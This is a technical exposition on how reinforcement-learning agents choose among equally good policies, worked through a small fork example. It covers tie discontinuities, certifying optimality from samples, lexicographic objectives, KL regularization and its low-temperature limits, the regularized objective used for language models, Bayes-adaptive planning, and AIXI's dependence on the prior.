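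If some actions are tied, an error below (1 − γ)Δ/2 still cannot put a suboptimal action on the list, but it can easily remove an optimal one.

### Why the chosen policy jumps at a tie

An agent follows one policy, so if several are optimal, a rule has to select one. Ideally, a small change in the reward would change the selected policy only slightly. Xu proves that this holds as long as each state has a single best action under the given reward and all rewards close to it. In a finite MDP, the policy then doesn't change at all. If actions tie for best in some state, a small change in the reward can change the selected policy abruptly.

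If the reward for a in s2 of the original fork rises from 1 to 1.01, Down is worth 0.9 × 1.01 = 0.909 and Up is still worth 0.9, so Down is the only optimal choice in s0. If the reward falls to 0.99 instead, Down is worth 0.891 and only Up is optimal. A change of 0.0001 has the same effect. To stay optimal, a rule that selects Up in the original fork has to switch to Down after any increase, however small, and a rule that selects Down has to switch to Up after any decrease. The choice changes in s0 even though the reward changes only in s2.

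Xu's general proof takes a tied action that the rule doesn't select, raises its Q* by ε, and uses the Bellman equation in reverse to calculate which reward would produce the new values. That reward differs from the old one by at most (1 + γ)ε, but it makes the action the only optimal one in its state.

Even if a policy randomises evenly among tied actions, a small change in the reward can make it jump. With m tied actions, each has probability 1/m until such a change makes one of them the only optimal action, and its probability then jumps to 1. Xu measures the jump by the share of probability that has to move, which is (m − 1)/m, or half in the fork and 90% with ten tied actions. Uneven probabilities don't prevent a jump either, because at least one tied action always has a probability of ½ or less, and a small change in the reward can make that action the only optimal one. The policy can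 stay continuous only if it sometimes takes suboptimal actions, as it does under regularization.

A small error in the reward function causes little loss of reward. An agent that kept going Up after the increase to 1.01 would lose 0.009. More generally, a policy that is optimal for a reward with errors of up to η loses at most 2η/(1 − γ) under the correct one. But Jhaveri and colleagues point out that policies with the same expected return can visit different states and have returns with very different variances. If the reward leaves out something important, such as the safety of the route, an error too small to notice could determine whether the agent takes a safe route.

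### When the agent has to learn from samples

An agent that doesn't know the rewards and dynamics has to estimate them, and its estimates always contain some error. Boone and Tuynman's example with θ shows that even when only one policy is optimal, the agent may never be sure that it has found it.

Their world has two states. In s1, the agent can stay for a reward of 2 or move to s2 for a reward of 0. In s2, it can stay for 2 + θ or move to s1 for 3. These are mean rewards, and each observed reward includes noise with a standard deviation of 1. Everything except θ is known. The only bias-optimal policy is to settle in s1 when θ is 0 or negative, and in s2 when θ is positive.

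If θ is 0, the agent can estimate θ to within about 0.01 after 10,000 observations of the unknown reward, and to within about 0.001 after a million, but some positive values always remain plausible.

The agent can still end up with the right policy. Boone and Tuynman give an algorithm whose probability of recommending a wrong one falls to zero. After t steps, it treats any gap smaller than t^(−1/4) as a tie and breaks it by the next criterion, here bias. The noise in the estimates shrinks faster than this tolerance, roughly as t^(−1/2), so a true tie eventually stays within the tolerance and any real difference eventually exceeds it. This can take a long time, since the tolerance only drops below 0.01 after 100 million steps, and the agent can never tell that it has waited long enough.

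To say which worlds allow a certificate, Boone and Tuynman use the optimality equation for average reward:

g + h(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ].

Here g is the gain and h(s) is the total reward in excess of the gain when starting from s. A policy is *Bellman optimal* if its own g and h satisfy the equation. Unlike the discounted version, this equation can have several solutions that differ by more than a constant. At θ = 0, it holds whenever h(s2) − h(s1) is from 1 to 2. This difference is 1 for the policy that settles in s1 and 2 for the policy that settles in s2, so both are Bellman optimal even though only one is bias optimal.

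By their theorem, if the agent can get from any state to any other, we can certify an optimal policy in finite time only if this kind of policy is unique. Uniqueness is also enough at any confidence level, and it makes no difference whether the aim is the best average, the best bias or Blackwell optimality.

Uniqueness is necessary because finite data can't distinguish a world from others that are close enough to it. If the agent stops and recommends a policy, it would probably have done the same in all of those worlds, so the policy needs to be optimal in all of them. But Boone and Tuynman show that when several policies are Bellman-optimal, at least two of them can each become the only policy with the highest average reward after an arbitrarily small change to the world. No policy is then optimal in all the nearby worlds. The change slightly lowers the reward for every action the favoured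 policy doesn't take, and adds a small chance of jumping to a random state, so that losses that would have happened only once keep recurring and affect the average.

When the model is known, you can test for uniqueness by finding a Bellman-optimal policy and checking two things. The first is that the policy is *unichain*, meaning that it ends up in the same set of recurring states wherever it starts. The second is that every action it doesn't take has a positive gap, where the gap is the left-hand side of the equation minus what that action would give on the right. The policy is the only Bellman-optimal one if and only if it passes both checks. Gast, Gaujal and Khun (2022) prove a closely related fact in *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time*. They show that if a unichain Bellman-optimal policy is not the only Bellman-optimal one, some action outside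 the policy has a gap of zero.

Both policies in the example are unichain, so the gaps decide the matter:

| θ | Policy tested | Gap of the other action in s1 | Gap of the other action in s2 | Only Bellman-optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | settle in s1 | 1 | 0.1 | yes |
| 0 | settle in s1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0.1 | settle in s2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | yes |

An agent that is still learning can apply the same test to its estimated world. Boone and Tuynman calculate a radius around that world within which the same policy remains the only Bellman-optimal one. The radius is smaller when the smallest gap is small, when the policy takes a long time to reach its recurring states, or when h varies a lot between states. The agent stops once its margin of error is smaller than the radius. If the true world has a unique Bellman-optimal policy, the agent is certain to stop eventually.

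The argument from nearby worlds doesn't depend on the optimality criterion, so it also applies to the discounted fork. Suppose an agent has to learn the fork's rewards from noisy samples and recommends a policy that goes Up and chooses a everywhere else. This policy is optimal, but the agent can never prove it, because a difference of 0.01 in one reward, or of any smaller amount, would make Down the only optimal choice. An exact tie therefore makes certification impossible, even though Up and Down are equally good.

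With near-ties, certification is possible but expensive. Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, study tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps, and assume from the outset that the optimal policy is unique. They give a lower bound on the number of episodes that any algorithm needs, which depends on how hard it is to distinguish the true world from the most similar one with a different optimal policy. For a single choice between two actions whose rewards have a noise of 1 and averages that differ by Δ, the bound works out at

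(8/Δ²) × ln(1/(2.4δ)),

where δ is the acceptable probability of error. With δ at 5%, a difference of 0.1 needs at least 1,700 episodes or so, and a difference of 0.01 needs about 170,000. As Δ approaches 0, the number grows without limit.

The usual solution is to require only a policy whose return is within some ε of the best. The agent then doesn't need to work out which of two nearly equal actions is better, and algorithms exist that stop in finite time whether or not there are ties. In the fork, such an agent could stop once it was confident that Up and Down were worth about the same, and recommend either.

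## How to choose among equally good policies

An agent that knows Up and Down are worth the same still has to choose one. If only expected discounted reward matters, either will do, and the agent can follow whichever optimal policy the solver returns. But the choice matters if someone also cares about anything else, such as side effects, the variance of the return, or which states the agent visits.

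In an example from Jhaveri and colleagues, one action always returns 2, and another returns 4 or 0 with equal probability. Both have an expected return of 2, but someone who would be ruined by a return of 0 should care a great deal which one the agent takes.

Xu gives a general condition under which a tie does harm. Suppose the intended reward is the stated reward plus a missing part. A policy that is optimal for the stated reward is suboptimal for the intended one if it ever reaches a state where another tied action would collect more of the missing part. In the fork, going Up might damage something, and the intended reward would subtract 0.2 for that. Up would then be worth 0.7, and a policy that goes Up would be optimal for the stated reward but not for the intended one. The tie in s1 does no harm to an agent that always goes Down, because the agent never reaches s1.

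Xu adds that the choice among equally good policies matters more for language models than for games. In Go, the particular moves hardly matter as long as the agent wins, but a language model's users receive the output itself and may notice large differences between two answers with the same reward.

### Fixed orders, second objectives and small bonuses

The simplest rule is to list the actions in a fixed order and take the first optimal one. If Up comes before Down and a before b, the agent goes Up and picks a. But renaming the actions can change the agent's behaviour.

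Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) avoid this by ordering outcomes in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a theoretical study of agents with misspecified goals. They number all possible probability distributions over outcomes and select the optimal policy whose distribution has the lowest number. If several optimal policies lead to that distribution, a second numbering, of the policies themselves, decides between them. The numbering is still arbitrary, but it makes "the policy the agent executes" well defined, which is all their proofs require.

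Someone with a reason to prefer one tied policy can state that reason as a second objective. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), the agent maximises a second reward among the policies that maximise the first. It learns a separate Q-function for each reward. In every state, it keeps the actions whose first Q-value is within a tolerance ε of the best, and from these it picks the one with the highest second Q-value. When it updates the second Q-function, it assumes that its later choices will also come from the actions it keeps.

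If the second reward is −0.2 for going Up, this agent goes Down. A different second objective can make it go Up instead. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) proposes looking for the most robust policy among those that do reasonably well at the original task. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of taking the wrong action on its second step. Going Up is still worth 0.9, because both actions in s1 give a reward of 1, but the value of going Down falls to 0.81. An agent that puts robustness second should therefore go Up.

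With zero tolerance, the second objective matters only when there is an exact tie. If Down were worth 0.8999, the agent would go Up even if the damage were enormous. A positive tolerance ε lets the second objective influence more choices, but the agent may lose some of the first reward. Skalse and colleagues show that the eventual loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), since the agent can give up ε at every step. At γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 0.01 could lead to a loss of 0.1. To guarantee that the agent converges to an exactly lexicographic policy, the tolerance must be smaller than any real difference between actions, and they acknowledge that people generally can't know this number in advance.

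Some problems with a second objective also need extra memory. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) considers routes where the first aim is to minimise the worst single cost and a later aim is to minimise the total. The state must include the worst cost so far, even while the agent is minimising the total. Thresholds cause more serious problems. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, say that earlier methods lacked guarantees because the Bellman equation doesn't apply to them, and that some could fail to reach the goal.

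A small extra reward can replace a strict second objective without a special algorithm. By the previous section's bound, if the extra reward is always smaller in size than (1 − γ)Δ/2, where Δ is the smallest nonzero action gap, it only breaks ties, and it breaks them exactly as the second objective would. In the fork, the limit is 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05, so a penalty of 0.04 for Up makes the agent go Down and changes nothing else.

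The difficulty is again knowing Δ. If Up had been better than Down by 0.01, the same penalty of 0.04 would have outweighed that difference. A small bonus can also have a large effect on behaviour, because even a tiny one can make any tied action the only optimal one. Developers of language models use bonuses of this kind for length and format.

### Regularization

Regularization changes the objective so that ties can't occur. The agent has a *reference policy*, π_ref, and pays for departing from it. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

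KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a) / π_ref(a)], summed over actions a.

The divergence of π from the reference policy is zero when the two policies agree, positive otherwise, and infinite if π uses an action the reference never takes. In each state it visits, the agent now receives its reward minus τ times this divergence, where the temperature τ is positive.

If the reference policy chooses uniformly among n actions, the KL divergence is ln n minus the entropy of π, so penalizing it is equivalent to rewarding entropy, apart from a constant. The constant can matter because an entropy bonus never subtracts from the reward, while a KL penalty never adds to it. The two can therefore differ in whether they encourage the agent to prolong an episode, for the same reason as the per-step bonuses in the delayed fork.

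The Bellman equation becomes the *soft Bellman equation*:

Q_τ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_τ(s′), summed over next states s′,

V_τ(s) = τ ln Σ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q_τ(s, a)/τ), summed over actions a.

The second line replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth approximation to it. The optimal policy is the *Boltzmann policy*:

π_τ(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp[(Q_τ(s, a) − V_τ(s))/τ].

Better actions gain probability relative to the reference, and worse ones lose it. Every action that the reference might take keeps some probability.

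### Why only one policy is optimal

Within a single state, the agent maximises its average Q_τ minus τ KL(π ‖ π_ref). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof for language models that works here too. The quantity to maximise can be rewritten as

V_τ(s) − τ KL(π ‖ π_τ).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only if π equals π_τ, so nothing else can be optimal.

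This assumes that Q_τ is unique. It is, because the smooth maximum, like the ordinary maximum, can't widen the gap between two guesses, so the contraction argument from the first section still works. *Regularized Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) states the same contraction for a family of penalties, and *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that each of these penalties gives a unique optimal policy.

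The regularized optimum is unique because the penalty is strictly convex, which means that a mixture of two different policies has a smaller penalty than the average of their penalties. If two policies tied for the optimum, their mixture would earn the average of their rewards with a smaller penalty than their average, so it would beat both. The mixture has to be made by tossing a coin once at the start to choose which policy to follow, because tossing it in every state can lose reward, as the fork showed. This averages how often the two policies take each action in each state, with later visits discounted.

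*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) gives a two-state example in which the penalty isn't convex in the policy's action probabilities, and uses the fact that it is strictly convex in the visit frequencies that some policy can produce. Jhaveri and colleagues state strict convexity for all distributions over states and actions, which is too strong. If two distributions differ only in how often they visit each state, and not in what the agent does there, the penalty is linear along the line between them. Strict convexity over the frequencies that policies can produce is enough for uniqueness.

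### The price in reward

The regularized optimum π_τ usually earns less reward than an optimal policy, but the loss is at most τD, where D is the smallest discounted total divergence from the reference among optimal policies. To see this, let π* be an optimal policy with divergence D. On the regularized objective, π* scores its reward minus τD, and π_τ scores at least as much because it maximizes that objective. The penalty can only lower a score, so the reward of π_τ is at least its score, and therefore at least the reward of π* minus τD.

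With a uniform reference, the smallest D in the fork is about 0.264. The actual loss occurs only when the agent goes Down and then picks b.

| τ | Chance of Up in s0 | Chance of b in s2 | Loss of reward from s0 | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 27% | 0.101 | 0.264 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 12% | 0.040 | 0.132 |
| 0.2 | 65% | 0.7% | 0.002 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 0.005% | 0.00001 | 0.026 |

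The loss falls much faster than the limit. Müller and Cayci prove that this happens whenever the reference gives every action some probability and the agent has some chance of visiting every state. Apart from a factor that changes more slowly, the loss shrinks like exp(−Δ/τ), where Δ is again the smallest nonzero action gap. In the fork, Δ is 1, and lowering τ from 0.2 to 0.1 divides the loss by about 150. When Δ is 0.01, the temperature has to be far lower before the exponential term becomes small.

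In return, the policy no longer jumps at a tie. If the reward for a in s2 rises from 1 to 1.01, the chance of Up at τ = 0.1 falls only from 65% to 63%. The policy becomes more sensitive to such changes as the temperature drops. At τ = 0.001, the same change cuts the chance of Up from 65% to about 0.02%.

The form of the penalty is also a choice. *Regularized Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* mentions Tsallis entropy, which uses squared probabilities instead of logarithms and can give bad actions a probability of exactly zero. With that paper's version, an agent in the fork never picks b in s2 at any temperature up to 1, so it loses no reward. It goes Up 61% of the time.

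### The form used for language models

For a language model, the situation is a prompt x and the action is a whole response y. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model, with β as the temperature. The solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where ∝ means that one divides by the total over all responses so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann policy for a problem with one step. *EXACT* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative of the objective to zero while holding the sum of the probabilities at 1.

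According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference is often the model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example responses. The penalty is included because the reward comes from a learned model, and a policy that maximised that reward alone could exploit the learned model's errors. Xu points out that the penalty also breaks ties in favour of the base model's existing style.

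The formula shows this second role. If two responses have the same reward, the exponential multiplies their reference probabilities by the same number, so the ratio between them stays the same for any β. Suppose the reference gives one correct answer a probability of 8%, another correct answer 2%, and wrong answers the remaining 90%. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0.

| β | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answers |
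|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 9% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0.04% |

With the same reward and β, a reference policy that favoured the second answer four to one would have led to a policy that gives the two answers probabilities of 20% and 80%. The formula therefore determines the policy only once someone has chosen π_ref and β. As β approaches zero, the policy maximises reward among the responses to which π_ref gives nonzero probability.

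People can also adjust the reference. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) raises the reference's probabilities to a power α before applying the reward, and shows that this is equivalent to adding a multiple of the reference's log-probability to the reward. With α = ½, the four-to-one preference in the example becomes two to one, and with α = 2 it becomes sixteen to one.

The variety of the resulting answers therefore depends on both the reward and the reference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures variety by the chance that two sampled responses are identical, and divides the difference between a trained model's answers and human answers into two parts. One part comes from imperfect training, and more data may remove it. The other comes from the objective and would remain even with perfect training, because the formula's optimum need not match the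 way people answer.

The formula describes the optimal policy but not the training that leads to it, which can also matter. Some developers periodically reset the reference to the current model. In theory, five rounds at β = 0.5 give exactly the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, because each round multiplies in another factor of exp(r/0.5). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this equivalence. It held for the learned reward, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a lower β. The paper looks for the explanation in the dynamics of training.

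### What happens as the temperature approaches zero

If regularization reduces reward, an obvious idea is to lower the temperature towards zero and keep the resulting policy. In the table above, the probability of going Up in the fork then approaches 65%. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the common remark that the policy approximates a uniform choice among the best actions, which with a uniform reference would mean going Up half the time.

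In s1, both actions give a reward of 1, so the agent can choose evenly, as the reference does, and incur no penalty. V_τ(s1) is therefore 1. In s2, the agent has to choose action a almost every time. The divergence between always choosing a and choosing evenly is ln 2, or about 0.69, so V_τ(s2) is close to 1 − 0.69τ. One step earlier, the value of Down is lower than that of Up by 0.9 × 0.69τ, or about 0.62τ.

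This difference vanishes as τ falls, but the Boltzmann policy divides it by τ, and the result stays near 0.62 at low temperatures. The odds of Up over Down therefore tend to exp(0.9 ln 2) = 2^0.9, or about 1.87 to 1, so the probability of Up tends to about 65%.

Three courses of action earn the maximum: Up then a, Up then b, and Down then a. Without discounting, the limit would give each a probability of one third, so Up would get two thirds. Discounting makes the later choice count for slightly less, so the exponent is 0.9 instead of 1.

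The bias can be much stronger if the difference in later freedom lasts. Suppose Up led to a world where both actions were always optimal, while Down led to one where only one action was ever optimal. The exponent would be 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and the agent would prefer Up by 512 to 1, even though the two would still be tied in reward.

Jhaveri and colleagues remove this bias with the *temperature decoupling gambit*. The agent computes Q at one temperature, σ, but acts at a higher one, τ, and lowers both so that σ/τ also goes to zero. In the fork, the difference in Q is now 0.62σ, and dividing it by τ gives 0.62σ/τ, which also goes to zero. With σ = τ², the agent chooses Up about 52% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 50.2% at τ = 0.01. The policy isn't optimal for the regularized problem at any positive temperature, but it converges to the reference policy restricted to the optimal actions in each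 state.

In a test on a three-state problem with γ = 0.9 and a uniform reference, the ordinary method settled on one of two optimal actions in the first state, while the decoupled method chose evenly between them.

Which limit is better depends on what one wants to spread out. The ordinary limit stays as close as possible to the reference over the whole course of behaviour, and in the fork it gives the three optimal courses probabilities of 33%, 33% and 35%. The decoupled limit preserves the most variety within each state and gives the same courses 25%, 25% and 50%.

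Jhaveri and colleagues prove that, in finite MDPs, the ordinary limit exists if at least one optimal policy has a finite divergence from the reference. This limit is the optimal policy with the smallest total discounted divergence over the states it visits. Müller and Cayci identify the same limit and show how fast the policy approaches it. The decoupled limit also exists in finite MDPs whenever the reference gives every action at least some fixed positive probability.

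Computing a limit is harder, because dividing by a tiny temperature also magnifies rounding errors. Jhaveri and colleagues estimated the distribution of returns in the example with a certain 2 and a gamble, at temperatures down to 10⁻⁹. With the ordinary method, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic gave different distributions. A 32-bit number near 1 has a rounding error of roughly 10⁻⁷, which becomes 100 when divided by 10⁻⁹ and can easily obscure a difference of 0.62. The decoupled version acted at the square root of the temperature, about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and was more stable but still susceptible to rounding errors.

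### Continuous actions

With a continuous range of actions, lowering the temperature may never lead to an optimal policy. An example from Jhaveri and colleagues has one state, and an action is any number from 0 to 1. The reward is 1 for exactly ½ and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy draws uniformly from the range. The optimal policy is to choose ½, but the reference has zero probability of drawing it. Any policy that picked ½ with positive probability would have an infinite divergence from the reference, so at every temperature the best regularized policy is the reference, with an expected reward of 0.

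They prove that the regularized values always converge to the best value available when we ignore any set of actions to which the reference gives zero probability. If the optimal values vary continuously with the action and the reference covers the whole range, this limit is the true optimum. The isolated point at ½ breaks that condition.

Even if the values converge, the policy might not. The policy depends on Q/τ, so an error in Q that shrinks in proportion to τ has a lasting effect on it. Jhaveri and colleagues know of no general result that the ordinary policy converges in continuous problems. They prove that the decoupled policy does, but they assume that the reference gives the set of best actions at least some fixed positive probability in every state and at every temperature. A reward with a single smooth peak violates this assumption under a uniform reference, because the only best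 action is a single point, which has probability zero. Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't determine how low the temperatures have to be.

### What each rule adds, and who has to justify it

Each rule completes the specification with something that neither the world model nor the reward contains.

| Rule | What it adds | Chance of Up in the fork | Who has to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | a list of actions or outcomes | 0% or 100% | the programmer, if anyone chose the order deliberately |
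| Second objective | another reward and a tolerance | 0% to avoid damage, 100% for robustness | the designer, who must say why it comes second and how much of the first reward it may cost |
| Small bonus | an extra reward and its size | the same, if the bonus is small enough | the designer, who must also show that it cannot overrule real differences |
| Regularization | a reference, a temperature and a form of penalty | 65% for a uniform reference and KL penalty as τ approaches 0 | whoever chose or trained the reference, and whoever set the temperature |
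| Temperature decoupling | a reference and two temperatures | 50% for a uniform reference, in the limit | whoever chose the reference |

If policies with equal reward differ in something that matters, such as damage or risk, a second objective or a bonus is probably a better way to choose among them than a reference model. The designer has to state the concern explicitly, so others can dispute it. With a reference model, the choice depends implicitly on the data used to train the model.

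A uniform reference still involves a choice, because it depends on how someone has divided behaviour into actions. Suppose the fork had two Up actions, "Up with the left hand" and "Up with the right hand", with identical consequences. The decoupled limit would then go Up two thirds of the time instead of half, and the ordinary limit 79% instead of 65%, even though the world and the reward were the same.

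## When the agent is uncertain which world it is in

An agent that doesn't know the dynamics can't calculate Q*, because Q* differs between the candidate worlds. Suppose the fork lasts a single step. Up always yields a reward of 1, while Down yields 2 in world A and 0 in world B. Down is optimal in A and Up is optimal in B, so the reward and the list of candidate worlds don't determine which action to take. The usual way to complete the specification is to add a *prior*, which gives each candidate world a probability before the agent observes anything.

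### The best act under a given belief

In Bayesian decision theory, the agent multiplies each world's prior probability by the *likelihood*, which is the probability of its observations in that world. It then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*. A *Bayes act* is an action with the highest expected utility under the posterior.

If the prior probability of A is 0.4, Down is worth 0.8 and the agent should go Up. If the agent first sees a green light, which appears with probability 0.9 in A and 0.3 in B, the posterior probability of A is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.18) = 2/3, so Down is worth 4/3 and becomes the Bayes act. When the probability of A is exactly ½, both actions are Bayes acts.

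Whether the Bayes act is unique depends on the utility as well as the belief. Suppose the agent estimates an unknown number and loses the square of its error. Lancaster University's *Week 5 Bayesian statistics* shows that the expected loss is then a parabola with its minimum at the posterior mean, so there is only one best estimate. If the agent instead loses the absolute error, any posterior median is a best estimate, and there may be many. For example, if the number is equally likely to be 2 or 6, every estimate from 2 to 6 has an expected absolute error of 2, but only 4 minimises the expected squared error.

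The best estimates under squared error and absolute error can differ even when each is unique. In a worked example from UCLA, the posterior is an exponential distribution that starts at the observed value x. The best estimate is x + 1 for squared error and about x + 0.693 for absolute error. Under absolute error, tripling the penalty for underestimates raises the best estimate to the 75th percentile.

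An agent can work out its Bayes act after seeing the data, without planning for every possible observation in advance. *Bayes estimators* (Hoff, 2013) proves that minimising the expected loss separately for each observation also minimises it overall, but adds that this alone doesn't show the resulting rule is unique.

### When an action also provides information

If the agent plays the one-step fork twice, going Down the first time reveals which world it is in. Let p be the prior probability of A, and suppose there is no discounting. Going Up twice earns 2. Going Down first earns 4 in world A, where the agent goes Down again, and 0 + 1 in world B, where it switches to Up. The expected total is

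4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p,

which is more than 2 when p is above 1/3. Going Up first and then Down earns only 1 + 2p, because the information arrives too late to use.

An agent with p = 0.4 should therefore go Up if it plays once, but Down if it plays twice. With N plays, Down is the best first action when p is above 1/(N + 1), so ten plays lower the threshold to 1/11. The threshold is also 1/11 if play never ends and γ is 0.9. The reward and the candidate worlds are the same in all these cases, but the optimal policy depends on the prior and the horizon.

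The general method is to include the agent's belief in the state. A *hyperstate* is a pair (s, b), where s is the ordinary state and b is the posterior over worlds. The probability of moving to the next state s′ is an average over those worlds:

P(s′ | s, b, a) = Σ b(w) P_w(s′ | s, a), summed over worlds w.

Bayes' rule then gives the new belief. The result is the *Bayes-adaptive MDP*, a larger problem whose dynamics are known even though those of the original world are not. In the repeated fork, going Down from belief p has probability p of making the agent certain that it is in A, and probability 1 − p of making it certain that it is in B. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits this formulation to Michael Duff and explains that an optimal policy of the larger MDP is the best policy for an agent with that prior.

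Such a policy depends on the agent's past in the original world, but in the larger one it depends only on the current hyperstate. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) notes that one can therefore find it by working backwards, as in the two-play example. The rules for ties also apply. For example, with two plays and p = 1/3, both first actions are optimal.

The agent still expects less than it would if it knew which world it was in. At p = 0.4, an agent that plays twice expects 2.2, while one that knew the world before choosing would expect 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) states the general rule that the Bayes-adaptive policy can't be expected to beat the optimal policy of an agent that knows the model. The two are equal if, for example, the prior puts all its weight on the true world.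 According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shortfall is typical of early learning, when the agent still has to explore.

Solving the larger problem exactly is rarely practical. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With two actions and two possible outcomes for each, there are about a million possible histories after ten steps, although some may lead to the same belief.

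As *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, a Bayes-optimal agent explores to reduce uncertainty only where this raises expected future returns. If p is 0.2 and there are two plays, the agent goes Up both times and ends with the belief it started with. If the world was A, it has earned 2 instead of 4 and has no way of finding out. The same happens in larger problems. Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, observe that if the agent leaves part of an MDP unexplored, infinitely many value functions generally fit what it has seen. The agent then has to rely on its prior to distinguish between them.

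### A prior over every computable world

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, applies this approach to every computable environment. An environment here is a program that takes the history of actions and observations and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. It doesn't have to be an MDP. The prior weight of an environment ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so an environment that needs 10 more bits gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI maximises expected discounted reward under the weighted mixture of all these environments.

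*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the prior, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. AIXI is impossible to compute, so it serves as a theoretical standard and not as a design.

AIXI's definition doesn't always determine a single policy. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that several actions may tie under the mixture, and they let AIXI break ties arbitrarily. A more serious difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so someone has to choose a *universal Turing machine*, a machine that can run any program. For predicting a computable sequence, a different choice changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter construct two priors to prove that AIXI has no such guarantee.

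The first is the *indifference prior*, for an agent with two actions and a lifetime of m steps. Every program on the machine begins with m extra bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine sends the environment the other action instead of the one the agent chose. All strings of m bits have equal weight, so each action has an even chance of being swapped, and nothing the agent learns at one step helps it with the next. The expected rewards therefore don't depend on the agent's actions, and every policy is optimal.

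Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. The result also fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

The *dogmatic prior* makes the agent follow an arbitrary computable policy π. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled to the same range. Leike and Hutter take an ordinary universal mixture and add an environment that behaves exactly like it while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from π. For a small number ε, they set the weights so that the punishing environment gets 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight, or about 99% if ε is 0.01.

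While the agent follows π, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so no observation can change the agent's 99% credence in the punishing environment. Departing from π is worth at most 0.01/1.01, because the agent can expect a positive reward only from the remaining 1%. Following π is therefore the only optimal choice as long as the agent expects π to earn more than 0.01. Similarly, the agent that always went Up at p = 0.2 could correct its belief only by taking an action that was suboptimal under that belief.

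The policy π can be very poor. For example, if π predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly, it earns an average reward of 1/3. With the corresponding dogmatic prior, AIXI does the same, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. The threat of future punishment has no effect on an agent that maximizes only its next reward, and Leike and Hutter note that AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction with a horizon of one step.

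If the agent's lifetime is finite, every policy π has a dogmatic prior under which π is the only optimal policy on the histories it can produce. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture itself. It gives each environment a twin that punishes departures from π, and moves most of the environment's weight to the twin. The problem therefore affects Bayesian agents in general, but Leike and Hutter mention an important exception. In MDPs where the agent can recover from any mistake, a Bayes-optimal agent does learn to act optimally if it looks further ahead as time goes on.

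These results also weaken two claims that AIXI is optimal regardless of the prior. The first is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy is Pareto optimal in this sense, because for any policy and any rival, some computable environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival. The second is that AIXI gets the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Under some universal priors, an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum.

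### Replies to the bad priors

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, an agent by Tor Lattimore that adds periods of exploration to Bayesian planning. Its average shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero whichever universal machine defines the prior. But this guarantee requires BayesExp to take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best policy from its current situation, so an agent that falls into an inescapable trap, where every policy earns nothing, has no shortfall.

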